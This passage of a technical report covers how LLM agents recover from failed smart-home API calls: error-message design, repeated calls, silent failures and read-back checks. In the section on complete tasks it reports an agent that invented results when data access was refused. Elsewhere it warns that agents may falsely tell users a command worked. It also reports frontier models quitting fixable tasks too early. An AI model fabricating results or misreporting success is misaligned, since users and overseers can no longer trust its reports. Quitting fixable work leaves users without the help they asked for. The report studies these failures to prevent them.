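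For each failure, Mehan recorded what an ordinary program could learn from the typed fields alone, meaning flags and numeric codes it can read without interpreting a sentence. Mehan then made a second count that also included what a reader could learn from the error text.

| Information in the reply | Typed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general kind of response needed, such as changing the request or logging in | 8 | 19 |
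| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| The tool, argument or login at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete repair, with nothing left to guess | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when repeating the call is safe | 0 | 0 |

All eight replies in the second row of the typed-field column had the code −32602. Five were for unknown tools and three were for invalid arguments, so a program could tell from the code that the request needed changing but not what was wrong with it. The three invalid-argument replies came back as protocol errors, although the current specification treats such errors as tool results. All ten servers used protocol versions from 2025. In three other cases, the text described a failure but the typed fields indicated success.

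The text was much more informative, and a language model can read it, but none of the 21 messages contained a complete repair. This standard is strict, because a message fails if the model has to look up or guess even one value. Mehan also judged the messages without the tool's schema or the original request, which a real agent would normally have. The sample is small, and one person coded all the messages. The low-risk probes also couldn't trigger timeouts or rate limits, for which a server might well include a waiting time.

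Mehan then showed the failures to two very small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and asked each to choose a type of response. Each model judged all 21 failures five times. Adding a code for the cause didn't help. Llama chose the preferred response 42 times out of 105 without the code and 39 times with it, and Qwen went from 6 to 5. When the message also stated the preferred response in prose, Llama chose it every time and Qwen 30 times. That mostly measures whether a model follows instructions, but it suggests that an error label is of little use to a small model that doesn't know how to respond to it.

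### The lamp error in four versions

None of these experiments used a device API, so what they imply for the lamp is an inference. Suppose the agent has sent `setBrightness` to a SmartThings lamp and the wrapper can return any of these messages:

| Error text | What the model can infer |
|---|---|
| `422 Unprocessable Entity` | Something in the request is wrong. It could be the device ID, component, capability, command or argument. |
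| `422. [0].command: setBrightness is not a valid value.` | The fault is in the command field. The model has to guess another name or look one up. |
| `Capability switchLevel on component main has no command named setBrightness.` | The name doesn't exist in this capability, so its documentation is the place to look. The capability may or may not have another command for dimming. |
| `Capability switchLevel on component main has no command named setBrightness. Valid commands: setLevel(level: whole number from 0 to 100).` | The right name is `setLevel`, and it takes a number from 0 to 100. The model can write the new request without a lookup. |

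The first message gives the agent no more information than Fewsats' agent had, and the second is close to what SmartThings already returns in the body. Going from the first to the second takes a developer almost no work, since the wrapper only has to keep the body. The fourth takes more work, because the wrapper must fetch the capability's definition and add its commands to the error. Ray and Goyal's results suggest that adding the commands could make the biggest difference for a small model that has no device documentation. For an agent like SAGE's, which reads the documentation before it writes the request, the second message might work nearly as well, as the raw errors did in LAST-CQ.

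The wrapper should list all of a capability's commands in its error message if there are only a few. "Did you mean" suggestions based on spelling work for typing errors such as `Smaple` for `Sample`, one of Tomczak's examples, but `setBrightness` and `setLevel` share little beyond `set`. A list can also reveal a permanent error. If jla's air conditioner had returned "Capability `custom.spiMode` has no commands", an agent would have had good reason to stop guessing names, though it still wouldn't have learned about the `execute` workaround.

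When an argument is wrong, the error should state the expected type and range, ideally with an example. A better message than "invalid NUMBER type" would be "`arguments[0]` must be a plain number from 0 to 100, for example `[50]`. Received an object with the fields `value` and `unit`."

Device names are harder to list. A large home may have more than 100 devices, and a list of alternatives could lead the agent to switch on the wrong one. The wrapper could list only devices of the same type in the requested room and, if there are none, report that instead of offering devices from elsewhere. Even a well-written message may not be enough, because its place in the conversation also matters.

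## Why do some models repeat the failed call or fail to stop?

Some agents send `setBrightness` again after reading that a lamp has no such command. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its test runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, but that count includes calls with changed arguments, which may be corrections.

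Unless the error is transient, repeating the call only uses up a round of the loop. The causes seem to differ between very small models and larger ones.

### Why recording a failure can make a repeat more likely

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether adding a failed call and its error text to the prompt makes a model less likely to write the same call again. It tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop without a graphics processor.

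The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and writing files. Gumaan started from correct calls and broke each one in a set way, for example by changing `find_contact` to `find_contacts` or dropping a required argument. A program then calculated the probability that the model would write the broken call, first with the prompt as it stood before the attempt and then with the call and its error text added. The difference is the corrective gain:

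*G* = log *P*(failed call, before the attempt) − log *P*(failed call, after the failure is recorded)

The probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking natural logarithms turns this product into a sum, measured in nats. *G* is positive if the error text makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the failed call in all six models, by an average of 17.38 nats per call, or 1.03 nats per token. This made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average, and a whole call of about 17 tokens roughly 35 million times as likely. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because any exact string of 17 tokens starts out very improbable. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from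 0.06 to 0.54.

A model doesn't always repeat a failed call that has become more probable. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the models would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Almost all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, with rates of 27% to 43%. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and zero for Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B.

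To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error text with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the effect into two parts:

−*G* = copying + meaning

Copying is the change in the failed call's log-probability when that call and a neutral reply are added to the prompt. Meaning is the further change when the error text replaces the neutral reply. On average, copying accounted for 14.5 nats of the total change of 17.4 nats, or 83%.

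If the models learned from the error, the meaning part would be negative, but it was slightly positive. This may be because the error text usually repeated the names of the tool and the faulty argument. In a second test, three of the models repaired Python programs and received real error messages from the interpreter. The error text made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed attempt, but having that attempt in the prompt led them to copy it, and this effect was many times larger.

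This fits a known mechanism in language models. Components called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the text the model is writing and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Once the model has written the first few characters of a call that is already in its prompt, these components make the rest of that call more likely.

A repeat was about as likely after a long error message that named the correct argument as after a short one. Quoting the failed call a second time raised the log-probability of a repeat by another 0.71 nats. In Ray and Goyal, listing the valid commands more than doubled the number of games won. Both results can hold, because Ray and Goyal tested larger models and counted successes, and a message can make the right call more likely without making the wrong one less likely.

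Repeating a failed call also makes the model more likely to repeat it again. When the prompt contained the same failed call twice instead of once, the log-probability of writing it again rose by another 3.3 nats, and with three copies by 4.0.

### Which remedies worked for the smallest models

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, with at most six steps per task. The table compares ways of handling a failed call. A run counts as a loop if it used all six steps and repeated an action.

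| After a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error text | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep the call, but ban the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
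| Description and ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option. It returns the prompt to what it was before the mistake, and greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same prompt, so the model repeats the mistake. Random sampling could produce a different second attempt, but Gumaan didn't test that.

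A description gives the reason for the failure without quoting the call. For the lamp it might be:

```
[attempt 1 failed: send_command, no command of that name on this lamp]
```

Across the six models, descriptions like this removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's probability. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed reduced it at least as much, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation. The model may still need the explanation to work out a better call. In the free-running test, repeats fell from 31% to 16%, a difference that could be due to chance.

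A description might help less with `setBrightness` than with an accidental error, because the model guessed that name from its training and can guess it again even if the name is no longer in the prompt. Gumaan saw signs of this when combining the two remedies, since the ban still had to block failed calls that the model could no longer see.

The ban sets the probability of a failed call's last token to zero once the model has written the rest of the call. This reliably prevented exact repeats of well-formed calls, but it didn't always stop the model from retrying essentially the same call. In one task, the model tried to write a number to a file, got an error, and made the same call four more times. With the ban, it repeated the call with fragments of the error message added as an extra argument. Such calls count as new, so the 8% in the table understates how often the model was stuck.

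When the model was told not to repeat failed calls, the probability of a repeat fell from 31% to 24%, which was within the range of chance. But the model solved 14 tasks with this instruction and 10 without it, an increase that probably wasn't chance and that Gumaan can't explain. The description and the ban reduced repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks solved, partly because this model had other problems, such as writing ordinary prose where the program expected a call, which it did in 18% of its actions.

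Reminding a model when it repeats a call may change its behaviour more than giving it a general rule in advance. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) monitored a coding agent on 90 bug-fixing tasks and intervened when it repeated a call or persisted with an approach that wasn't working. In one case the agent ran the same search three times, received a short reminder, and went on to run the tests. When an intervention during a longer unproductive stretch was justified, the agent made a substantial change 62% to 91% of the time, depending on the setup. Short reminders worked best overall. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, and the number of bugs fixed stayed about the same.

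### Larger models and the place of the error text

Woo and colleagues studied models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that most gave up too easily. Their first experiment tested six open models in 60 scenarios with tools that only look things up, such as flight times and parcels. In each scenario, a call failed with a transient, fixable or permanent error. The fixable errors named the value to change.

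The researchers varied whether the model received a sentence telling it to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. They also varied where the error appeared. Ordinarily it stays in the tool result. In the other version, the program deleted the failed call and its result, and added a note to the user's message with the tool's name, its arguments and the error. The table shows how often each model took the right next step, in percent.

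| Model | Fixable: ordinary tool result | Fixable: guidance in tool result | Fixable: note with guidance | Permanent: ordinary tool result | Permanent: note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 93 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
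| Qwen3.6 35B | 38 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

With an ordinary tool result, five of the six models corrected 2% to 80% of fixable errors. They repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors, where repeating it was right, but stopped after every permanent error. Llama 3.1 8B corrected or repeated the call in 98% of cases and almost never stopped. Much of this looks like a tendency to stop or continue after any error. However, Llama must have processed the fixable error messages, because it used the corrected values.

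The low scores may exaggerate the problem for a home agent because these conversations had no system message, the standing instructions that usually come first in a prompt, whereas agents in SMH-Bench have instructions to correct a rejected call and retry.

The guidance also tells the model what to do, so the high scores show that models follow a clear instruction, not that they can work out how to respond to an error. The placement of the guidance still mattered for transient errors, where putting it in the tool result raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0% to only 8%, while putting the same guidance in a note raised it to 100%. A note without the guidance worked nearly as well for transient and fixable errors, but with that note Qwen2.5 7B stopped after only 30% of permanent errors.

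### Why Llama wouldn't stop

When the note replaced the failed exchange, Llama 3.1 8B kept calling the same tool until it reached the five-turn limit in 55 of 60 scenarios with a permanent error. Changing the wording didn't help. Even when the prompt included "Do not call any tool again.", the model didn't stop in any of 60 cases.

Changing the structure of the conversation did help. When the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a new user message after it, Llama stopped in 59 of 60 cases. It also stopped more often after consecutive failures, in 41 cases after two and 58 after three. In Gumaan's much smaller models, however, extra copies of a failed call made another repeat more likely.

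Woo and colleagues then tested this arrangement on new scenarios with all 13 models. The program kept the failed call and its result, and put the note and guidance in a new user message. After permanent errors, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 98% of the time, whereas it never stopped when the program deleted the exchange. Llama 3.3 70B stopped 95% of the time with an ordinary tool result, 2% after deletion, and 100% with the exchange kept and the note added. Deleting the exchange therefore made this larger model continue when it would usually have stopped.

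For the other 11 models, whether the program kept or deleted the exchange made almost no difference on average, as long as the note and guidance were there. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better when the program deleted the exchange.

The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions of a coding agent. With ordinary tool results, one model from the smaller group and one from the larger took the right next step in about 21% and 23% of these cases. Keeping the exchange and adding the note raised these rates to 56% and 58%. Deleting the exchange gave 51% and 46%, but only the second model did clearly worse, statistically, than when the exchange was kept. A long session may contain details that the note leaves out, which would make keeping the history more useful.

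### What happened in complete tasks

In these experiments, the researchers knew what kind of error each call had caused, but a wrapper in normal use has to identify it. Woo and colleagues therefore built the method into an inference engine, the program that runs the model, with fixed rules that classify errors by their text. When the rules couldn't classify an error, the engine added nothing.

On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 or 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient errors, on which Qwen3 8B's success rose from 3% to 43%. The rules gave correct guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and wrong guidance for 4%. A version that was given each error's type raised success by another 17 to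 19 points, even though it put the guidance in the tool result. So if a wrapper can identify why a call failed, passing that reason on can help more than moving the message.

The method had no measurable effect on Kraishan's Loud/Quiet benchmark, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final result of a multi-step task. The engine also added no guidance for a missing tool, one of the benchmark's three explicit faults.

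The last test used a coding agent that had to download data, write the results to a file and check them. In one version, the data service always refused access because the agent had no token. The agent ran six such tasks with each of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. With ordinary error messages, it wrote a results file in 5 of the 12 runs, and since it had no data, it must have invented the results. It contacted the service an average of 7.7 times per run with the 8B model and 3.8 times with the 32B model.

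When the engine added the note, the agent made one request in each run, reported the problem to the user, and never wrote a file. The difference is large, but the test involved only one agent and six tasks. A home agent with the same fault might keep sending commands it has no permission to send, or falsely tell the user that the lamp is dimmed.

### Should the failed call stay in the prompt?

Gumaan's results favour removing the failed call, while Woo and colleagues' favour keeping it. Both sets of results indicate that simply deleting it is risky. They differ on the effect of keeping it, and model size is a likely reason.

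Woo and colleagues calculated the same corrective gain for most of their own models and found the opposite sign. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token in the group with 3 to 35 billion weights and +0.52 in the group with 27 to 70 billion. Recording the failure therefore made each token of the failed call, on average, about 0.6 times as likely as before. The failed call became more likely in only about 12% of cases.

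Gumaan's data already showed a trend in this direction. Among the SmolLM2 models, the gain per token rose from −1.21 at 135 million weights to −0.71 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted to all six models reached zero at about 38 billion weights, but Gumaan warned against relying on this estimate because leaving out one model could move it to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The newer results suggest that the gain becomes positive at a smaller size, but they can't establish what size because the two studies used different tools and errors.

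A positive gain isn't always useful either, because a model that has become less likely to repeat a call may give up after a transient error.

The two studies also removed different things. Gumaan's descriptions leave out the failed call's arguments, while Woo and colleagues' notes list them, so the model can still see what it tried after the original exchange is removed. Neither study tested the other's remedy in full. Both used greedy decoding, and neither tested frontier models or household devices.

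In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on puzzles that it had to solve through tool calls, and measured how often it repeated its most recent completed call. It did so in 3.3% of samples when the prompt contained that call and its result, and in 48.8% when the researchers removed both. At points where the model had previously got into a loop, the rates were 15.3% with the full record, 17.6% with a one-line description and 43.3% with no record. Most models of this size would probably do about as well with a short description as with the original call. These were completed calls, though, and many had not failed.

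If a home agent runs on a model with fewer than 2 billion weights, a developer has good reason to try replacing the failed call with a description. With a larger model, it is safer to keep the call and add any guidance after it. Some Llama models need particular care. In Woo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B never stopped after a permanent error when the original exchange was missing, even if a new user message described it.

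Failed calls can also drop out of an agent's history without the developer choosing to remove them, because many agents summarise their history when it gets too long and the summary may leave those calls out. In Chen and colleagues' tests, summarising made Qwen3 8B loop more often. It repeated a call and got the same result in 57% of tasks, up from 29% without summarising. Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro also looped more after summarising. With summarising on, it failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Harder tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the loops may not account for the whole gap.

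### Frontier models that stop too soon

In recent frontier models, stopping too early may be a bigger problem than failing to stop. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, in simulated tasks where the models could act only through the tools provided. When a model's own call was malformed, it corrected the call and completed the step in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on the fault. These rates barely changed whether the error message gave the cause, a correct suggestion, a wrong one, or only "Operation failed." Models like these could probably replace a bad argument in a lamp command without much help from the error message.

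The wording mattered when the fault lay outside the call. The table shows how often the agent completed the step after two such faults.

| Fault and error text | Average of five models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login: cause only | 82% | 75% |
| Expired login: cause, and advice to run a terminal command | 45% | 6% |
| Expired login: cause, and the name of the login tool | 84% | 75% |
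| Rate limit: cause, and "Wait before retrying." | 6% | 11% |
| Rate limit: cause, and advice to wait and call the named tool again | 88% | 89% |

The agent had no terminal, but it had a login tool and had used the necessary details earlier in the conversation. GPT-6 Astra still usually stopped and left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu think newer models take written instructions more literally, so a suggestion they can't follow can keep them from trying another fix that is available. OpenAI's guidance supports this, describing Astra as quicker than earlier models to hand work back.

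The results for rate limits are harder to judge because the simulation accepted a second call immediately, so an agent that tried again always benefited. A real service would have rejected that call until the quota period had passed. An agent without a clock can't tell when that is, which is another reason to let the wrapper handle these waits.

### What repetition does to the value of a retry

Repeating a failed call violates the retry formula's assumption that retries are independent, because resending a rejected request will produce the same rejection unless the error was transient.

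Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, illustrates the gap with published results from a coding agent called Verdent. It fixed 76.1% of a set of software bugs at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts should have fixed 98.6%:

1 − (1 − 0.761)³ = 0.986

To match the real result, the later attempts must each have had a success rate *r* of only about 11%:

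0.812 = 1 − (1 − 0.761)(1 − *r*)², so *r* ≈ 0.113

Yang attributes the drop to the failed attempts that remained in the agent's prompt, and advises developers to clear the prompt before each retry. The figures don't establish that cause, because the bugs left after the first attempt are harder regardless of what the prompt contains. This effect can be large. In another of Yang's examples, the coding agent USEagent started afresh each time, and its success rate rose from 33% on the first attempt to 50% within five. It would have reached 87% if every attempt had an independent 33% chance of success. Clearing the prompt can also make results worse, as Gumaan's experiment with deleted attempts showed.

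In the earlier example, an agent gets 70% of its requests right the first time and fixes half of the remaining failures at each retry, so it reaches 92.5% after two retries. If 30% of its retries exactly repeat the failed call, the chance of a repair falls from 50% to 35% per retry, and the agent reaches only 87.3%. If the agent instead repeats the failed call every time for the same 30% of initial failures, it reaches 85.8% after two retries and can never exceed 91%.

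The wrapper can easily detect an exact repeat by comparing each new request with those the API has already rejected. Refusing to send the repeat protects the device but doesn't stop the agent from proposing it again. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of rerunning the call, but in 71% of tasks Qwen3 8B still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. They had more success training the model to prefer the action that had later got it out of a loop. This cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57% to 6%, though the model solved about as many tasks as before. A developer who can't retrain the model could have the wrapper stop after a second identical request and tell the user which command the device rejected.

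## Which wrong calls return no error at all?

An agent can start correcting a call only if something reports a failure. When SmartThings returns 200 and the lamp stays dark, the wrapper has no error text to pass on, and the agent will probably tell the user that it has dimmed the lamp. The call may have been valid but wrong for the request. The platform may have accepted a command that it will carry out later or never. Or the device may have failed without the failure appearing in the reply.

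### Valid calls that don't match the request

Dimming the wrong lamp is clearly a mistake, even though the server accepts the call. Sometimes it's unclear whether a valid call was wrong, as in one of SimuHome's results.

On indirect requests, such as a complaint about the light in a room, GPT-4.1 often gave lamps a transition time of two or three seconds, and SimuHome checked the brightness before the fade had finished. When Seo and colleagues waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's score rose from 44% to 62%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which had set the transition time to zero, scored 62% without the delay.

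Seo and colleagues treat this as the agent's error because, they say, the prompt specified immediate changes. However, the agent prompt they published has no such instruction, and in their appendix they give a different reason, that the users hadn't asked for a gradual change. Seo and colleagues also wanted to check the brightness quickly, before anything else in the room affected it.

The test seems mostly at fault. Someone who finds a room too dark is unlikely to mind a three-second fade, and a request that doesn't mention speed leaves the choice to the agent. The benchmark's description says an indirect request succeeds if the brightness has moved in the right direction, so a lamp partway through a fade should arguably have passed. The agent would be at fault if GPT-4.1 was in fact told to make changes immediately, or if the user had asked for light at once.

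### Commands that a platform accepts but may not carry out

In the forum thread *REST API does not accept some commands/options*, a user set the mode of an air conditioner through the SmartThings API. Three modes worked and returned the status COMPLETED. The mode `quiet` had no effect and returned ACCEPTED, which confirms only that the command was received. The phone app and the remote control could both select that mode. A wrapper that treats every HTTP 200 response as a success would miss the difference in status, which was the only clue that the command had failed. Treating ACCEPTED as a failure would also be wrong, since SmartThings' documentation shows that status for ordinary light commands.

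Companies that connect their own clouds to SmartThings get a similar reply. According to SmartThings' *actuate commands*, the success code 204 means only that the command is valid and the sender has permission to issue it. Neither reply confirms that the device is online.

Google Home's interface for device makers is more informative. The maker's software returns a status for each device, and Google defines SUCCESS, PENDING for a queued command expected to succeed, and OFFLINE for an unreachable device. If a hub is offline and none of its lights can respond, Google's *Errors and exceptions* lets the software return a single `deviceOffline` error for the whole request. If only some lights are offline, the reply lists the errors next to those lights. A request to switch on seven lights can therefore succeed for three and fail for four, and a wrapper that checks for errors only at the top of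 the reply would miss all four failures.

Scheduled commands, like those in SimuHome, have the same problem over a longer period.

### Success replies that leave out the failure

In *Samsung VR7000M Powerbot*, a SmartThings user tried to start a robot vacuum and got a 200 response, but the vacuum didn't start. The user then looked up the device's status and found error code 415 and the message "cleaning is not available to this Robot Cleaner Movement". An agent would have seen this error only by making a second request.

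In Home Assistant, a failure that raises no exception can reach the model as an ordinary result. An add-on developer reports in *Raise an exception when a service call is made* that Home Assistant silently ignores commands to unavailable devices. The developer couldn't work around this by raising an exception in the add-on.

Another user had set a smart socket to switch off an electric blanket at five in the morning. The socket stayed on, and the only sign of the failure was a log message, also used as the thread's title: *Referenced entities switch.elektrische_deken_2_socket_1 are missing or not currently available*. The same message covers an unknown identifier and an offline device, so an agent can't tell from it whether to correct the name or wait for the socket to reconnect. In this case the name was probably right, since a push button could switch the same socket. These are individual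 reports, and Home Assistant may have changed since. A log entry helps an agent only if the wrapper copies it into the tool result.

There are no counts of how many device APIs return no error for a wrong call, but other APIs often fail this way. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned HTTP status 200 with a count of all records, up to 691 times too large. With two other kinds of mistake included, 11 of the 15 failed silently at least once. Similarly, if a lamp API ignores unknown arguments and an agent misspells the transition-time argument, the lamp would change at once and the reply would look normal.

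### How often agents notice a bad result

Two benchmarks compare visible and silent failures. In both, researchers inserted the faults into the replies to calls, so the benchmarks measure whether an agent notices a bad result rather than its own mistake.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* used 24 tasks in simulated systems such as file storage, travel booking and vehicle control. Six models, three of which reason at length before answering, ran 1,920 trials. In most trials, one call went wrong in one of four ways. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed argument produced an error message. In the fourth case, the call succeeded but returned wrong data, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels agreed with a human's in 86% of a sample.

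| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% |
| Renamed argument | 91% | 59% |
| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% |

The agents noticed nearly all the faults that came with an error message but missed about four in ten of the wrong values. The last column compares only the state of the simulated system, so wrong values look harmless there because they changed only what the agent read. If a thermostat's reply contained 19°C instead of 24°C and the agent passed that on to the user, the final state would still match.

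The models that reason at length detected faults at a rate 9 percentage points lower than other models from the same family. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result. They detected 60.6% of the wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it.

ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Woo and colleagues improved recovery by changing how the error text reached the model, also includes faults that return no error text. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built it from 270 simulated tools, 36 of them for connected devices. Each of its 400 tasks runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit, returning an error code, or silent, returning a well-formed reply whose content makes no sense, such as a negative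 stock count. Faults of either type can affect one call or persist. An agent recovers by retrying, by finding another route, or by stopping if there is none. The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models whose prompts included a warning that tools might fail.

| | One call affected | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81% | 38% |
| Silent error | 28% | 18% |

When a fault affected only one call, repeating that call would have been enough in both rows, so the drop from 81% to 28% comes mostly from agents that didn't realise they needed to repeat it. The gap is smaller for persistent faults because agents often failed to recover from those even with an error message.

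The warning helped strong models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of the tasks when there were no faults. With a silent fault in one call, it completed 7% under the standard prompt and 43% with the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 28%. Differences between the prompts and the faults may explain why this seems to conflict with Kraishan's result. ToolMaze's prompt listed what to look for (missing fields, unreasonable values, wrong types) and included an instruction to stop if no approach worked. Its faults were also easier to spot, since many were physically impossible or self-contradictory. A prompt can't help much when the wrong value is plausible, such as a room temperature of 19°C.

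### Adding a notice to a suspicious result

A program can check results more consistently than a model, and it can turn a silent failure into something like an error message. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that uses normal runs to infer which properties always held for each tool. For example, a field might always be present, a price always positive, or a value in the reply always equal to the one in the request. When a later result breaks such a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and adds a notice, which the model can ignore, with the broken rule and a list of other tools that might do the job.

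The main test ran four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. With the notices, the models completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1%), up from 35 (10.9%) without them. The notices turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures.

The list of tools produced the gain. The models did no better with a notice that omitted the list than with no notice, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Describing the broken rule made no detectable difference, though the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. This agrees with Ray and Goyal's finding that models benefit most from a list of things they can do next. The result may carry over poorly to homes, where there is often only one way to dim a lamp.

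False alarms did little net harm. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it. Five results improved with the monitor and five got worse.

The monitor can only find faults that break a rule it has learned. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested it on faults modelled on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. The monitor caught about 46% of these faults. It found 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary text.

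Dip and colleagues got much worse results from warnings. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, and the server silently made mistakes, such as ignoring a condition. Outcome Monitors rarely reacted, because a wrong count looks like any other count. Dip and colleagues' own program, SilentGuard, uses a rule that any correct database must satisfy. In a smart home, for example, the number of lamps that are on plus the number that are not must equal the total. If the totals disagree, the database has not applied the condition correctly.

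| What the program did after a failed check | Wrong answers, average of seven open models |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% |
| Warned it, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% |

The models usually reported the suspect number despite the warning, often with lower confidence. Allowing them to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number worked for every model. SilentGuard mostly replaces a wrong answer with no answer, so it prevents false reports but does not complete the task. Without a check, three recent OpenAI models did little better than the open ones, with 70.2% wrong answers. SilentGuard reduced this to 0.5%.

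The equivalent for a device agent would be to withhold the success message until something confirms the change. SmartThings' reply to a lamp command contains only an ID and a status, so the wrapper has to get confirmation elsewhere.

### Reading the state back

The simplest confirmation is to read the lamp's level after setting it. Dip and colleagues include this among the checks that a correct API should pass, but they haven't tested it. In outline, the wrapper would do this:

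```
send setLevel(50)
repeat once a second, for up to 10 seconds:
    level = read the lamp's level
    if level is 50:
        return "The lamp's level is now 50."
return "Command accepted, but after 10 seconds the level is " + level
```

If the lamp doesn't respond, the last line gives the model an error message even though the platform sent none. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 recovered from most of its failed schedules once the failures were reported to it, so even a short message like this could help.

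| Situation | Does reading the state back expose it? |
|---|---|
| The air conditioner accepts `quiet` but stays in its old mode | Yes |
| The lamp is offline and its recorded level stays at 20 | Yes |
| The lamp is offline but the platform records the requested level anyway | No |
| The fan's speed is set to high but its power is off | Only if the wrapper also reads the power |
| The agent dimmed the wrong lamp, or chose the wrong level | No |
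| The command is scheduled for tomorrow | Not until it has run |

The check compares the device's state with the agent's request, so it can't reveal that the request was wrong. If an agent dims the bedroom lamp to 50 by mistake, it will read that lamp's brightness and find it at 50, as requested.

Checking too early causes false alarms. A lamp that takes three seconds to fade would fail a check after one second, as it did in SimuHome, and the agent might then try to fix a command that was working. Even a long wait may not be enough. In Amazon's service for connected devices, a command can reach TIMED_OUT status before the device reports success, according to AWS's *Start and monitor command executions*. The message after a failed check should therefore describe the change as unconfirmed.

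The right waiting time depends on the device. In *WTH why do failing scripts not raise an error while assisting?*, a Home Assistant user's script starts a robot vacuum and waits up to 30 seconds for the robot to report that it is cleaning or the dock to report that it is emptying the robot. If neither report arrives, the script aborts.

Most commands wouldn't need the full wait, because the wrapper can stop as soon as the state matches. If a working command takes *t* seconds to show up, a share *q* of commands never does, and the limit is *D* seconds, the average wait is:

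(1 − *q*) × *t* + *q* × *D*

With *t* = 1, *q* = 5% and *D* = 30, this is about 2.5 seconds. The wrapper should do the checking itself, since calling the model again for every reading would take longer and cost more.

The wrapper can wait for the event that SmartThings sends when a device's state changes, instead of repeatedly checking the state. SmartThings may not send an event if the lamp was already at 50, so the wrapper should read the level before waiting.

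The delay is easiest to justify when nobody is there to see the result. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of silent failures in an agent system in regular use. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Someone in the living room will notice at once that the lamp hasn't dimmed, but probably nobody will notice at five in the morning that an electric blanket is still on.

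## When can a retry, or the error text itself, do harm?

An agent can safely send another request after a 422, because the platform refused the first one and the lamp did nothing. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the lamp carried out the command. If it did, a retry can undo the change or double it.

### Commands that are safe to repeat

A command is idempotent if running it twice leaves the device in the same state as running it once. In symbols, *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the state the command produces from state *x*.

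| Command | State before | After one command | After two |
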